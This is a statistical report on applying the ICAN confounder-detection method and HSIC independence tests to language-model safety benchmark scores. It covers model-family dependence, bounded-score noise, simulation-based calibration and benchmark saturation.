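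PhyloLM, a method from 2024, calculates a genetic distance between models by treating each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as the variant of that gene. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applied it to 30 models, using 128 prompts and 32 responses per prompt from each model. The study's own distance measure ranked pairs of models differently from PhyloLM, so an analyst shouldn't expect any one method to settle which models are related.

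Similarity between models harms this test only if it remains in the residuals. An analyst can fit a curve predicting one score from the other, then check whether the residuals of two models from the same family are closer together than those of two unrelated models. Shuffling the family labels many times shows how large a difference chance would produce.

If they are closer, the panel contains less information than its row count suggests. Suppose that scores from the same developer correlate at ρ and scores from different developers do not correlate at all. For estimating an average score, n rows are then worth

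n² / (n + ρ(Σm² − n))

independent rows, where m is the number of models from each developer. In this roster Σm² is 2,826. With ρ = 0.5, the 192 rows are worth about 24, which is fewer than the 36 rows left after choosing one model per developer. Above a correlation of about 0.32, an analyst could estimate the average more precisely by throwing 156 models away, because the full panel gives Qwen so much weight. The formula applies to averages and not to tests of independence, but it gives a sense of the scale of the problem.

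| Choice | Rows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every model | 192 | The p-values assume an independence that the rows lack |
| Keep one model per developer | 36 | The result may depend on which models the analyst keeps |
| Draw one model per developer at random, many times | 36 per draw | The draws overlap, so together they still represent only 36 developers |
| Leave out whole developers at random, many times | Most of the 192 | This shows how unstable the result is but does not correct the p-value of any one run |

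Repeatedly drawing one model per developer seems the best default. Always keeping each developer's flagship would be simpler, but it would leave mostly strong models, which cover only a short stretch of the curve. Ordinary bootstrapping, which draws with replacement, is a poor choice here because a developer drawn twice can contribute identical rows, and rows that match in both T and their residuals look like dependence.

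Subtracting each family's average from its scores would also remove the similarity. But it would remove the effect of any common cause that acts at the developer level, such as how much the company spends on safety training, and that may be the cause the analyst is looking for.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives each model family a hidden variable that all its members share. The error of its estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of families, not models. The data cover 285 models from 170 families, but the paper counts a fine-tuned model and its base as separate families because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. This choice is more defensible for safety scores than for most others, since developers teach refusal largely through fine-tuning. However, the results of *LLM DNA* suggest that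 170 is on the high side.

### Measuring dependence

The algorithm needs a measure of dependence that can detect more than correlation. Janzing and colleagues use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which checks whether pairs of models that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in the other. For variables a and b measured on N models, it is

HSIC = tr(KHLH) / N²

K_ij = exp(−(a_i − a_j)² / 2σ_a²)
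L_ij = exp(−(b_i − b_j)² / 2σ_b²)

K and L are tables of similarities, in which entry (i, j) is 1 if models i and j have the same value and falls towards 0 as their values move apart. H is the identity matrix with 1/N subtracted from every entry, and multiplying a table by H on both sides removes its row and column averages. The trace, tr, then adds up the products of matching entries. With infinite data and this choice of similarity, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent.

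In the earlier example, the caution setting took the values −1, 0 and +1, complaints occurred only at the extremes, and the correlation was exactly zero. With 100 cases at each setting and 2σ² = 1 for both variables, HSIC is 0.048. If the setting and complaints were independent, with the same individual distributions, HSIC would average about 0.0005 in samples of 300.

The kernel width σ determines how close two values must be to count as similar. If σ is too small, every model resembles only itself, and if it is too large, all models look alike. Janzing and colleagues set 2σ² to the median squared distance between pairs of points, a common rule of thumb.

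To get a p-value, they approximate HSIC's distribution under independence with a gamma distribution. The alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles one column many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an HSIC at least as large as the real one. This test needs no approximation and takes little time on a small panel, but plain shuffling still assumes that the rows are unrelated.

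### The algorithm

Janzing and colleagues' algorithm, ICAN, estimates a single curve (û(T), v̂(T)) and, for each data point, here a language model, a position T̂ on that curve. The residuals are N̂_X = X − û(T̂) and N̂_Y = Y − v̂(T̂).

1. Rescale both scores to variance 1.
2. Fit an initial curve that passes close to the points.
3. Hold the curve fixed and choose the positions T̂ that minimize HSIC(N̂_X, N̂_Y) + HSIC(N̂_X, T̂) + HSIC(N̂_Y, T̂).
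4. Test each of the three pairs for independence. If no p-value is below the threshold, for example 0.05, stop and report the curve, the positions and the ratio of the noise variances.
5. Otherwise fit a new curve to the new positions and return to step 3.
6. After K rounds without success, conclude that no confounder model fits.

Two standard tools, Isomap and Gaussian process regression, produce the initial curve. Isomap links each point to its nearest neighbours, measures distances along the resulting network and places the points on a line so that these distances change as little as possible. This gives each point a first position even if the scatter plot bends back on itself. Gaussian process regression then fits one smooth function predicting X from the position and another predicting Y, with the smoothness and noise level chosen to make the data most probable. The procedure then alternates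 between moving each point to the nearest spot on the curve and refitting the curve.

Taking the nearest spot on the curve as the final estimate of T fails, as Janzing and colleagues show with a simulated example. They already knew the curve's general shape and had only four numbers to estimate, and their estimates were good (3.92, 4.01, 0.98 and −0.99, where the true values were 4, 4, 1 and −1). But the residuals failed the independence tests, with p-values of 0.05, 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴, even though the data came from a confounder model.

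The failure occurs because the shortest line from a point to a curve meets the curve at a right angle. Where the curve is vertical, this line is horizontal and N̂_Y is almost zero; N̂_X is almost zero where the curve is horizontal. The size of each residual therefore depends on the position along the curve, even if the true noise is the same everywhere.

The two residuals also become dependent on each other. Suppose that along the line, the jailbreak rate falls by one unit for each unit that the refusal rate rises, both on the rescaled axes, and that a model's true noise is +0.3 in refusal and −0.1 in jailbreaks. The nearest point on the line gives a residual of +0.1 for both rates, and the rest of the noise is mistaken for a difference in T. Every model near this line gets two equal residuals, whatever its true noise.

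Step 3 corrects this by moving the points along the curve until the dependence is as small as possible. In the four-number example, the p-values rose to 1.00, 0.65 and 0.80. Janzing and colleagues don't minimize dependence from the start because that often gives curves that fit very badly.

For a panel of 200 models, the search has to adjust 200 positions. Janzing and colleagues ran a general-purpose MATLAB routine for 5,000 iterations, which is probably too few to find the true minimum, so the result depends on where the search starts and when it stops. They stopped early partly because extreme values of T can produce large residuals that appear independent even when the real noise is not. They call the iteration limit a heuristic that worked well in practice.

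The algorithm also tests T, N_X and N_Y for independence only in pairs, although under the model they are jointly independent. Three variables can be pairwise independent even when any two of them together determine the third.

### What the 2009 experiments found

Janzing and colleagues tried the algorithm on three simulated data sets and one real one. The p-values in the table come from the final positions.

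| Data | N̂_X and N̂_Y | N̂_X and T̂ | N̂_Y and T̂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Common cause | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.23 | Model fits |
| 2. Much more noise in X than in Y | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Model fits, ratio about 5 |
| 3. Noise that depends on T | not given | not given | 0.00 | No model fits |
| Air pressure at two weather stations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | Model fits |

Data set 1 had 200 points scattered around a curve made of random bumps, with uniform noise between −0.035 and 0.035. The estimated values of T were close to the true ones, except that they ran in the opposite direction, which the model allows. A direct effect of X on Y did not fit (p = 0.0015), and Janzing and colleagues ruled out an effect of Y on X by looking at the plot.

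Data set 2 is the earlier example where the algorithm estimated a ratio of 5 instead of about 114. The gap may be even wider after rescaling, because Y covers roughly ten times the range of X in the scatter plot, so the true ratio would become much larger than 114. Janzing and colleagues note that the difference is "reduced, but still noticeable". An estimate pulled towards 1 makes a direct effect look like a common cause. If the pull were always this strong, a true ratio of 10 could easily come out near 1.

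In data set 3 the noise clearly depended on T, so no confounder model should fit. The algorithm correctly returned that result after five rounds. This is encouraging because it shows that the minimization can't remove every dependence, but this was only one data set, and the violation was obvious.

The real data were 150 air pressure readings from January 2000 at two airport stations, KABE in Pennsylvania and KABI in Texas. Janzing and colleagues expected time to be the common cause. All three tests rejected independence after the initial fit (0.00, 0.00 and 0.02), and none did after the minimization. The estimated values of T put the readings in almost exactly the order in which the stations recorded them, although the algorithm never saw the times.

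But this is a favourable case because the points trace a thin path, so the noise is small, and a benchmark panel will rarely look like that. Weather also changes slowly, so readings taken close together would share some of their noise, much as scores from related language models do. Janzing and colleagues don't give a variance ratio for the air pressure data, so this experiment does not test the rule that separates a common cause from a direct effect. They also include no real pair of variables with a known direct effect.

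### Why the p-values are too high

Step 3 chooses the hidden positions to make HSIC small, and step 4 then tests whether HSIC is small. If an analyst knew the true positions and the model was correct, each p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about one in 200 would round to 1.00. In the fits that Janzing and colleagues accepted, including the four-number example, six of the 12 p-values are 1.00. A p-value of 1.00 here therefore mostly shows that the search for hidden positions succeeded, not that the confounder model fits unusually well.

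In *Regression by dependence minimization and its application to causal inference* (2009), Mooij, Janzing and colleagues saw the effect in the simpler problem with no hidden variable. They simulated 300 points from Y = X² + E, where E was skewed noise independent of X, and fitted the curve by minimizing HSIC. The fitted residuals looked more independent of X than the true noise did, with a p-value of 0.55 compared with 0.24.

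Fitting the curve with least squares or Gaussian process regression instead would have led an analyst to reject the true model, with p-values of 0.0010 and 0.0028 respectively on the same data. Both methods work best with normally distributed noise, and this noise was far from normal.

Minimizing dependence can also make a wrong model appear to fit. Mooij and colleagues tried the method on eight pairs of real variables with known causal directions and reported six correct answers. For one of the other two pairs, the p-value was 0.38 for the wrong direction and 0.012 for the right one, which they attributed to overfitting. Gaussian process regression had favoured the right direction for that pair, with p-values of 0.011 for the right direction and 0.00005 for the wrong one.

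The overfitting problem should be worse in ICAN. Mooij and colleagues adjusted one smooth function and penalized complicated ones. ICAN adjusts a separate hidden position for every model, with no penalty and only a limit on iterations. For a panel of 36 models, it fits 72 scores by adjusting 36 positions and the shape of the curve.

So an analyst shouldn't compare ICAN's p-values with those of an ordinary regression. In data set 1, the confounder model passed after a search over 200 positions, while the direct model failed after a regression that assumes normal noise, although the noise was uniform. The conclusion was right, but the comparison favoured the confounder model. Fitting the direct models by minimizing HSIC too would make the comparison somewhat fairer.

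A small panel makes all this worse, because independence tests have little power with few data points. With 36 rows, the confounder model will probably pass, and both direct models may pass too.

### Later evaluations

Few independent evaluations of the algorithm exist. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) credits it with detecting pure confounding "with some success" in a review of related work, but cites only the original experiments. Gilligan-Lee, Hart and colleagues (2019) ran the most detailed later test in *Leveraging directed causal discovery to detect latent common causes*, where they proposed rival methods and compared them with ICAN, which they call CAN.

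The simulations used ten data sets of 250 points for each combination of causal structure and noise. The table covers the cases with additive noise, where the confounder model's assumptions hold. Each cell gives the share of correct answers among the data sets for which the algorithm could fit a model.

| Simulated structure | Normal noise | Uniform noise | Exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, first curve | 40% of 5 | 33% of 9 | 57% of 7 |
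| Direct effect, second curve | 43% of 7 | 66% of 3 | 50% of 5 |
| Common cause, first pair of curves | none fitted | none fitted | none fitted |
| Common cause, second pair of curves | 80% of 5 | 66% of 3 | 100% of 1 |

(One entry must contain an error, since half of five is not a whole number.) The algorithm found a model for 45 of the 120 data sets. If the other 75 are counted as failures, it gave the right answer for about one in five of all the data sets.

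These results are bad, but they probably understate what the algorithm could do on benchmark scores. The curves were extreme. One includes the term e^(3A), which is 1 when A is 0 and about 8,100 when A is 3, so a few distant points dominate the rescaled data. Bounded scores can't grow like that. On the other hand, the algorithm usually failed even though Gilligan-Lee and colleagues didn't require the two residuals to be independent of each other, which saved computing time and should have made it easier to fit a model.

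Their own methods were right at least 95% of the time on the same four structures. One modified an algorithm called IGCI, which was almost perfect on most of their simulated direct effects but had scored only 74% on a standard collection of real cause-effect pairs. High accuracy on these simulations is therefore weak evidence of high accuracy on real data.

Mooij and colleagues reported in 2014 that the additive noise method chose correctly between X → Y and Y → X for 63% of real pairs, give or take 10 percentage points. Guessing would score 50%. That task assumes there is no hidden cause, which makes it easier than ICAN's. None of the ICAN experiments with a stated sample size used fewer than 150 data points. An analyst with 36 developers has no published evidence about how often ICAN would be right.

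### Calibrating the test by simulation

The analyst can produce some of that evidence. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose their thresholds using simulated data with known causes, and recommend using data of similar origin to the data under study. Nobody has a collection of benchmark pairs with known causal relations, so the closest substitute is to simulate panels that resemble the real one:

1. Fit the two direct models and the confounder model to the real panel.
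2. Generate perhaps 1,000 artificial panels from each fitted model, with as many rows as the real panel. For X → Y, draw refusal rates from the observed ones, add a little random variation to avoid exact duplicates, apply the fitted curve and add a residual drawn at random. For the common cause, draw the position and the two residuals separately, which makes them independent.
3. Run the entire algorithm on every artificial panel, including the initial curve and the search over positions, with the same limits on iterations and rounds.
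4. Compare the real panel's results with those of the artificial panels.

This brings the p-value closer to its usual meaning, because the same search is run on every panel and so no longer gives the real one an advantage. For example, if the test statistic is the sum of the three HSIC values after minimization, and 130 of the 1,000 artificial common-cause panels have a sum at least as large as the real panel's, the calibrated p-value is about 0.13.

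The simulations also supply the missing threshold for the variance ratio. A ratio of 3, for example, favours Y → X if ratios of 3 or more are common among the artificial Y → X panels and rare among the common-cause panels. If they are common in both, the panel is too small or the curve too straight for the test to distinguish the two explanations. It makes sense to run the simulations before looking at the real ratio, because they may show that the test isn't worth running.

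Any error in the fitted model carries over to the simulations. In data set 2, an analyst who simulated from the fitted confounder model would have used a noise ratio of about 5, when the true ratio was at least 114. The common-cause simulations should therefore cover a range of noise ratios and some straighter curves, and the analyst should rely on a conclusion only if it holds across most of them. If the panel keeps several models per family, the artificial panels should have the same family structure, with part of the noise shared within each family.

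Simulations can also test whether the algorithm rejects panels that violate the confounder model, such as panels with both a common cause and a direct effect of one score on the other, or panels whose noise grows along the curve. If the algorithm accepts most of these, a good fit to the real panel is weak evidence that the model is right.

An analyst can also check the algorithm on real data by splitting one benchmark's prompts into two random halves and treating the results as two scores. Each model's underlying refusal rate is then a common cause by construction, and the two halves have equally large sampling errors, so the ratio should be close to 1. This test is hard because the relationship is a straight line, which can leave the ratio undetermined. But if the algorithm reports with high confidence that one half causes the other, its results on two different benchmarks deserve little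 trust.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a result or repeat it:

- the number of models and of families, the rule for assigning models to families, and how the analyst chose which models to keep
- the dates of the runs, the number of prompts, any prompts in both benchmarks, the judge for each one, and how much the scores changed when repeated
- the scatter plot with the fitted curve, and whether û and v̂ are invertible
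- the kernel widths, Isomap's number of neighbours, the search routine, its starting points, and the limits on iterations and rounds
- all three HSIC values and p-values, before and after the minimization
- the results for both direct models, fitted by minimizing HSIC in the same way
- the variance ratio, its range across random draws of one model per family, and the share of each noise that is sampling error
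- the calibrated p-value, and how often each simulated structure led to each conclusion
- every pair of benchmarks the analyst tried, including those for which no model fitted

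## How scores between 0 and 1 break the additive noise assumption

Simulating artificial panels soon produces impossible scores when the scores are percentages. The simulation adds a randomly drawn residual to a point on the fitted curve. If that point is a strong model's 95%, and the residual comes from a middling model that refused 9 points more often than the curve predicted, the artificial model refuses 104% of harmful requests. This happens even when the code is correct, because under the additive noise model any residual can occur anywhere on the curve. That is impossible for a score with an upper and a lower limit unless the residuals are small.

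### How much noise fits between the limits

Take a score X = u(T) + N that always lies between 0 and 1, with N independent of T. Because of the independence, the largest noise value can occur at the highest point of the curve, and the smallest at the lowest point. So

max u + max N ≤ 1
min u + min N ≥ 0.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(max u − min u) + (max N − min N) ≤ 1.

The range of the curve and the range of the noise can add up to at most 1. If expected scores run from 0.30 to 0.95, the noise has a range of at most 0.35, so a model can score up to 30 points below its expected score but no more than 5 points above it. The 5-point limit applies to every model in the panel, including one with an expected score of 50%. But with 100 prompts, sampling error alone gives that model's score a standard deviation of 5 points, and it will beat its expected score by more than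 5 points in about 14% of runs.

The noise could still have a fairly large variance, but only with a strange distribution. Since it averages zero, its variance can't exceed 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 points. It reaches that limit only if six models in seven lie exactly 5 points above the curve and the seventh lies 30 points below it. Symmetrical noise could have a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

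The additive noise assumption gives the noise the same distribution everywhere on the curve, so if the curve reaches the ceiling, the noise can never be positive. Noise that averages zero and is never positive must always be zero. If one AI model has an expected score of exactly 100% on a benchmark, the assumption therefore implies that no model's score on that benchmark contains noise, and an expected score of 0% has the same effect. Under the rule of Janzing and colleagues, X causes Y if X has zero noise and u is invertible, so a literal reading could label a benchmark a cause because one model has a perfect expected score on it. In practice, scores visibly scatter elsewhere on the curve, and with enough models the tests will reject independence.

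### Two kinds of noise that shrink at different rates

Real scores stay between 0 and 1 because their noise shrinks near those limits. If a model refuses each of n prompts independently with probability p, the sampling error in its refusal rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). With 100 prompts, that is 5.0 percentage points at p = 0.5 and 1.0 percentage point at p = 0.99.

When the prompts are fixed and the analyst only reruns them, this formula gives an upper limit. Let θ_m be the probability that the model refuses prompt m. The variance of the refusal rate across reruns is then

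(p(1−p) − Var θ) / n,

where p is the average of the θ_m and Var θ is their variance across prompts. Suppose a model always refuses 90 of the prompts and refuses each of the other 10 half the time. Its average is 95%, for which the simple formula gives 2.2 points, but the true figure is 1.6. If it always refused 95 prompts and never refused the other five, reruns would not change its score at all. Something close to this may be common. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, repeatedly gave GPT-4o mini the 100 harmful prompts of a benchmark called JailbreakBench and found the same refusal behaviour on nearly all of them. However, a different set of 100 prompts would have given a somewhat different score, and the simple formula covers that variation too if the prompts are a random sample.

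Model-specific variation is harder to predict because it depends on how models differ. It is convenient to assume that its size is constant on the logit scale, which replaces a score p with log(p/(1−p)). On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, and values have no upper or lower limit. Adding 0.5 multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.65, so a policy with that effect would raise one model from 50% to 62% and another from 99% to 99.4%. This seems more realistic than adding 12 points to both, but actual policies may not work this way.

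Converting back to percentages multiplies a small change on the logit scale by p(1−p), the slope of the logistic curve. The standard deviation of the model-specific variation is therefore about 25 times smaller at 99% than at 50%, while sampling error is only about 5 times smaller. The next table shows approximate standard deviations in percentage points for 100 prompts and model-specific variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale.

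| Expected score | Sampling error | Model-specific variation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

With 100 prompts, most of the noise comes from real differences between models when scores are below about 96%, and from sampling error when they are higher. Adding prompts reduces the sampling error but makes the noise vary more with the score, so the additive noise model fits less well. With 100 prompts, the noise is about 12 times larger at a score of 50% than at 99%. With 10,000 prompts, it is about 25 times larger, because almost all the remaining noise comes from differences between models.

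### Whole numbers, ties and one-sided errors

On a benchmark with 100 prompts, a model can only score a whole number of percentage points. If the curve puts one model at 94.3% and another at 94.8%, the first can have residuals such as −0.3 and +0.7, and the second can have residuals such as −0.8 and +0.2. The two models have no possible residual in common, so the residual depends on the position on the curve. Strictly speaking, no smooth rising curve with independent noise can produce such scores. An independence test with a kernel several points wide will not detect one-point steps, but it might detect the 5-point steps of a benchmark with 20 prompts.

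Ties matter more when scores are close to 0 or 1. Suppose 36 models all have a true refusal rate of 99%. With 100 prompts, about 13 of them will score 100%, another 13 will score 99%, seven will score 98% and the other three will score less. Their ranking is due entirely to chance. Their errors are also lopsided, since no model can score more than 1 point too high but some could score 3 or 4 points too low. Errors around 50% are symmetrical, so both the shape and the size of the noise depend on the true rate.

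Many tied scores can stop the test from running. If 26 of 36 models have the same refusal rate, more than half of the pairs of models are at distance zero. The median distance, which sets the kernel width, is then also zero, and the similarities are undefined. If the analyst then picks a width by hand, that choice may affect the result.

Errors in judging single answers are also one-sided. Schennach discusses misclassification, where the true and recorded values are both limited to a few possibilities. The highest true value can only be recorded too low and the lowest only too high, so the error can't average zero at every true value. Judging whether an answer is a refusal or compliance is a case of this, because the judge can only mistake one for the other.

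Suppose a judge mislabels 3% of refusals and 3% of compliant responses. A model that refuses everything then scores about 97%, and a model that refuses half the prompts still scores about 50%. The curve u can absorb this bias if the judge errs at the same rate for all models. But the effective ceiling is now 97%, and scores will cluster near it even if no model reaches 100%.

### How a common cause can look like a direct effect

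When the noise is not additive, the test can pass perfectly and still give the wrong answer, so the analyst gets no warning. The following example, constructed for this report, shows this and is easy to check by hand.

Let X be an index of general capability with no upper or lower limit, and let Y be a refusal rate. A common cause T affects both, and there is no direct link:

X = T + N_X
logit Y = T + e

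T is normal with variance 1, N_X and e are normal with variance 0.25, and all three are independent. Let L = logit Y. X and L each have variance 1.25, and their covariance is 1, the variance of T. The best straight line for predicting X from L therefore has slope 1/1.25 = 0.8. The residual R = X − 0.8L has variance 1.25 − 0.8 = 0.45 and is uncorrelated with L.

Zero correlation doesn't usually imply independence, but it does here because R and L are jointly normal. Since Y determines L and L determines Y, R is also independent of Y. So

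X = 0.8 log(Y/(1−Y)) + R, with R independent of Y.

This is exactly the direct additive noise model with Y as the cause. It is also a confounder model in which N_Y is zero and v is invertible. The decision rule therefore gives Y → X, and the analyst concludes that refusing harmful requests makes models more capable.

A larger panel of AI models would only strengthen the mistaken conclusion, because the additive noise model for Y → X fits the true joint distribution exactly. The one for X → Y fails because refusal rates vary less at higher capability. Their standard deviation is about 15 points among AI models with a capability index of 0, but only about 6 points among those with an index of 3. The test results would look much like those for the Old Faithful geyser, with a large p-value in one direction and a tiny one in the other.

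On the logit scale, the two variables are jointly normal and linearly related, so the data contain no information about causal direction. Converting the logits to percentages makes the relationship curved, and the method infers a direction from the curve. But the curve comes from reporting refusals as a share of prompts, and it carries no information about causes.

The variance formula behind the decision rule gives the same wrong answer for a related reason. With X and Y exchanged, the formula attributes variance in Y around the curve to noise in X if that variance grows with the square of the curve's slope. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1−p). Noise that is constant on the logit scale has a standard deviation proportional to p(1−p), so its variance also grows with the square of the slope. The formula therefore attributes noise in the refusal rate to the capability index.

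The result does not depend on the two noises being equal. If N_X has variance a and e has variance b, then

X = L/(1 + b) + R, with Var R = a + b/(1 + b),

and R is again independent of Y. Setting a = 0 makes the capability index an exact measure of T, so that capability directly affects refusal and the correct answer is X → Y. The method still gives Y → X, now with a residual variance of 0.2 when b = 0.25. It reverses the true arrow.

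The exact result requires normal distributions on the logit scale and a refusal rate free of sampling error. If capability is skewed or clustered, the residuals will depend somewhat on Y, and an analyst with a large enough panel of models would detect the dependence. With a few dozen models the analyst probably wouldn't, and the comparison would still favour refusal as the cause as long as the noise shrinks roughly in proportion to the slope.

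### When both scores have limits

Two safety scores both have limits, and then neither direct model fits. Let X be the refusal rate and Y the share of attacks that a model resists, which is 1 minus the jailbreak rate. Both now have noise on the logit scale:

logit X = T + d
logit Y = T + e

with d and e normal with variance 0.25. Among models with the same refusal rate, logit Y is normal with mean 0.8 × logit X and variance 0.45. In percentages, its spread depends heavily on X:

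| Refusal rate | Standard deviation of attack resistance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 points |
| 90% | 9 points |
| 99% | 2 points |

As the refusal rate (X) approaches 100%, attack resistance (Y) approaches 100% too, and its spread goes to zero. If Y were a function of X plus independent noise, the spread would be the same at every X, so it would be zero everywhere, which it isn't. The example is symmetrical, so X can't be a function of Y plus independent noise either.

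The confounder model doesn't fit either if both of its curves rise with T. In this example every combination of the two scores is possible, including a refusal rate very near 0 with attack resistance very near 1, although AI models with that combination are extremely rare. With additive noise, a score can come arbitrarily close to its lower limit only if its curve is near its lowest point, and to its upper limit only if its curve is near its highest. An AI model with those two scores would need u near its lowest and v near its highest at the same T, which is impossible when both curves rise. With enough data, the analyst rejects all three explanations, even though the true one is a common cause.

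An analyst who has rejected both directions might still choose the one that fits less badly. Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2023), in *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery*, tried this on two pairs of real variables, one with day of the year as the cause of temperature and the other with solar radiation intensity as the cause. Independence tests rejected both directions for both pairs, but choosing the direction whose residuals depended less on the supposed cause gave the right answer each time.

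But a score that assumes normal noise selected the wrong direction for the solar radiation pair. It multiplies the variance of the supposed cause by the variance of the residuals and selects the direction with the smaller product. The product for the wrong direction was 0.91 times the product for the right one. The score also selected the wrong direction for the day of the year when Schultheiss and Bühlmann used only the first 183 days, during which temperature mostly rises. It selected the right direction when they used April to September, when temperature rises and then falls.

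Benchmark scores are likely to resemble the failures. Additive noise on a score between 0 and 1 must be bounded, so it can't be normal, and refusal rates and jailbreak rates probably have a monotonic relationship. Schultheiss and Bühlmann proved that if the true relationship is linear with non-normal noise, a flexible regression combined with this score will usually select the wrong direction and never the right one. For example, let the cause and the noise both be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the effect be three times the cause plus the noise. The product is then about 7% smaller for the wrong direction, however much data there is.

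### Which mistake to expect

The limits on a score can shift the result in different directions, even within one panel. Suppose capability X directly causes the refusal rate Y, and the only noise is sampling error from 100 prompts. Expected refusal follows a logistic curve, and X is normal on the logit scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The true noise in X is zero, so the ratio Var N_X / Var N_Y should be zero.

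An analyst estimates the two noises by comparing two places on the curve. Where expected refusal is 50%, the variance of Y is 0.0025 and the slope of the curve is 0.25. Where it is 90%, they are 0.0009 and 0.09. So

Var N_Y + 0.0625 Var N_X = 0.0025
Var N_Y + 0.0081 Var N_X = 0.0009.

The solution is Var N_X = 0.029 and Var N_Y = 0.00066. After rescaling both variables to variance 1, the ratio of these noise variances is about 1.1, which suggests a common cause. Comparing 50% with 99% instead gives a ratio of about 10, which suggests that refusal causes capability. Both conclusions are wrong, and which one the analyst reaches depends on the points compared.

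A score is saturated when most models sit near its ceiling or floor. Suppose true refusal rates have an average of 98.5% and a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 prompts, sampling error adds a variance of about 1.5 squared points to the true variance of 1, so noise makes up about 60% of the variance of the measured refusal rate, X. If noise makes up 10% of the variance of the jailbreak rate, Y, the ratio of the two noise variances after rescaling is 6. Janzing and colleagues accepted a ratio of about 5 as evidence for Y → X, so the analyst would conclude that jailbreak resistance causes refusal, even though refusal looks like the effect only because the models' true refusal rates are too close together for 100 prompts to distinguish them well.

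If the curve u flattens completely at the ceiling, it takes the same value over a range of T and so isn't invertible. The rule then can't return X → Y, however small the noise in X is, even if X directly affects Y.

| Situation | Likely wrong conclusion |
|---|---|
| One score has limits and its noise is constant on the logit scale; the other has no limits | The score with limits causes the other |
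| One score has limits and only sampling error; the other has no limits | Common cause or a reversed arrow, depending on the part of the curve |
| One score is saturated and the other is well spread out | The well-spread score causes the saturated one |
| The curve for one score is flat at the ceiling | Common cause, or an effect of the other score |
| Both scores have limits, in a large panel | No confounder model fits |
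| Both scores have limits, in a small panel | Common cause, because the search over hidden positions can hide the uneven noise |

These are tendencies, and the last row is a guess, because no one seems to have run ICAN on simulated benchmark scores of this kind. The guess is based on how easily ICAN's residuals pass their own tests.

### Checking a panel for these problems

The most useful check is to plot the residuals against the fitted score. The residuals should come from an ordinary regression, because ICAN fits the values of the hidden cause to remove the pattern the plot is meant to reveal. If the points form a funnel that narrows towards 0% or 100%, the noise isn't additive.

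How quickly the residuals narrow near 0 or 1 helps identify the kind of noise. The analyst can regress the log of the absolute residual on the log of p(1−p), where p is the fitted score. The slope should be about 0 for additive noise, 0.5 for sampling error and 1 for variation that is constant on the logit scale. With 36 models whose scores are spread between 50% and 99%, the standard error of the slope is about 0.2. That is precise enough to tell 0 from 1, but a slope of 0.7 could easily come from sampling error, logit-scale variation or a mixture of the two.

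If the noise is additive, the highest fitted score plus the largest positive residual should not exceed 100%, and the lowest fitted score plus the largest negative residual should not fall below 0%. The five invented models pass this check. Their lowest fitted jailbreak rate is 8.1% and their largest negative residual is −3.1 points, which leaves 5 points to spare. Failing the check would be strong evidence against additive noise, but passing is only weak evidence for it, because five models give little information about the largest noise that could occur.

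The analyst should also count the models at exactly 0% and 100%, and those within two standard errors of either. A histogram is better than a count alone because the effective ceiling may be lower than 100%, as it was for the judge with a 3% error rate. A cluster of models at 97% with none above it is as much of a problem as a cluster at 100%.

The variance formula provides another check, because it can return a variance below zero. In the example with two limited scores, the curve that predicts the refusal rate from attack resistance has a slope of about 0.73 where resistance is 50% and 1.16 where it is 90%. The variance of the refusal rate falls from about 233 to 82 squared points between the same two places. The equations are

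Var N_X + 0.53 Var N_Y = 233
Var N_X + 1.34 Var N_Y = 82,

which give Var N_Y ≈ −186. No noise has a negative variance, so the additive model must be wrong. In general, the estimate of Var N_Y is negative when the scatter in X is smaller where the curve is steeper. The estimate of Var N_X is negative when the scatter grows faster than the square of the slope.

In a small panel, a slightly negative estimate can also arise by chance, because the analyst has only a few models near each place on the curve. The analyst can simulate panels with additive noise to see how often that happens. The calculation is worth repeating for several pairs of places even if every variance is positive, because in the sampling-error example all the estimates were positive and only the change in the ratio from 1.1 to 10 revealed the problem.

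### How crowded the scores are in practice

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and factuality. It rated saturation as high or very high in 29 of them, and very high in 14. The share rated high or very high was 43% among benchmarks released in the past two years and 55% among those more than five years old, but this difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference to saturation.

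Their definition of saturation differs from the one that matters for additive noise, which is scores close to 0 or 1. They divide the difference between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error to get R. The saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the top five models are hard to tell apart, which can happen at any score. If the top five all score 40%, the benchmark is saturated in this sense, although their scores are far from either limit. A benchmark with a clear winner has a low index, even if dozens of weaker models score near 0%.

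The figure of 29 also depends on an unusual standard error, in which Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of test items with its square root so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. For a benchmark with 100 items on which the best model scores 98% and the fifth 95%, this gives a saturation index of 0.87 (high), while using all 100 items gives 0.26 (low). When they used the full number of items in a sensitivity analysis, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), so it is more trustworthy than the count.

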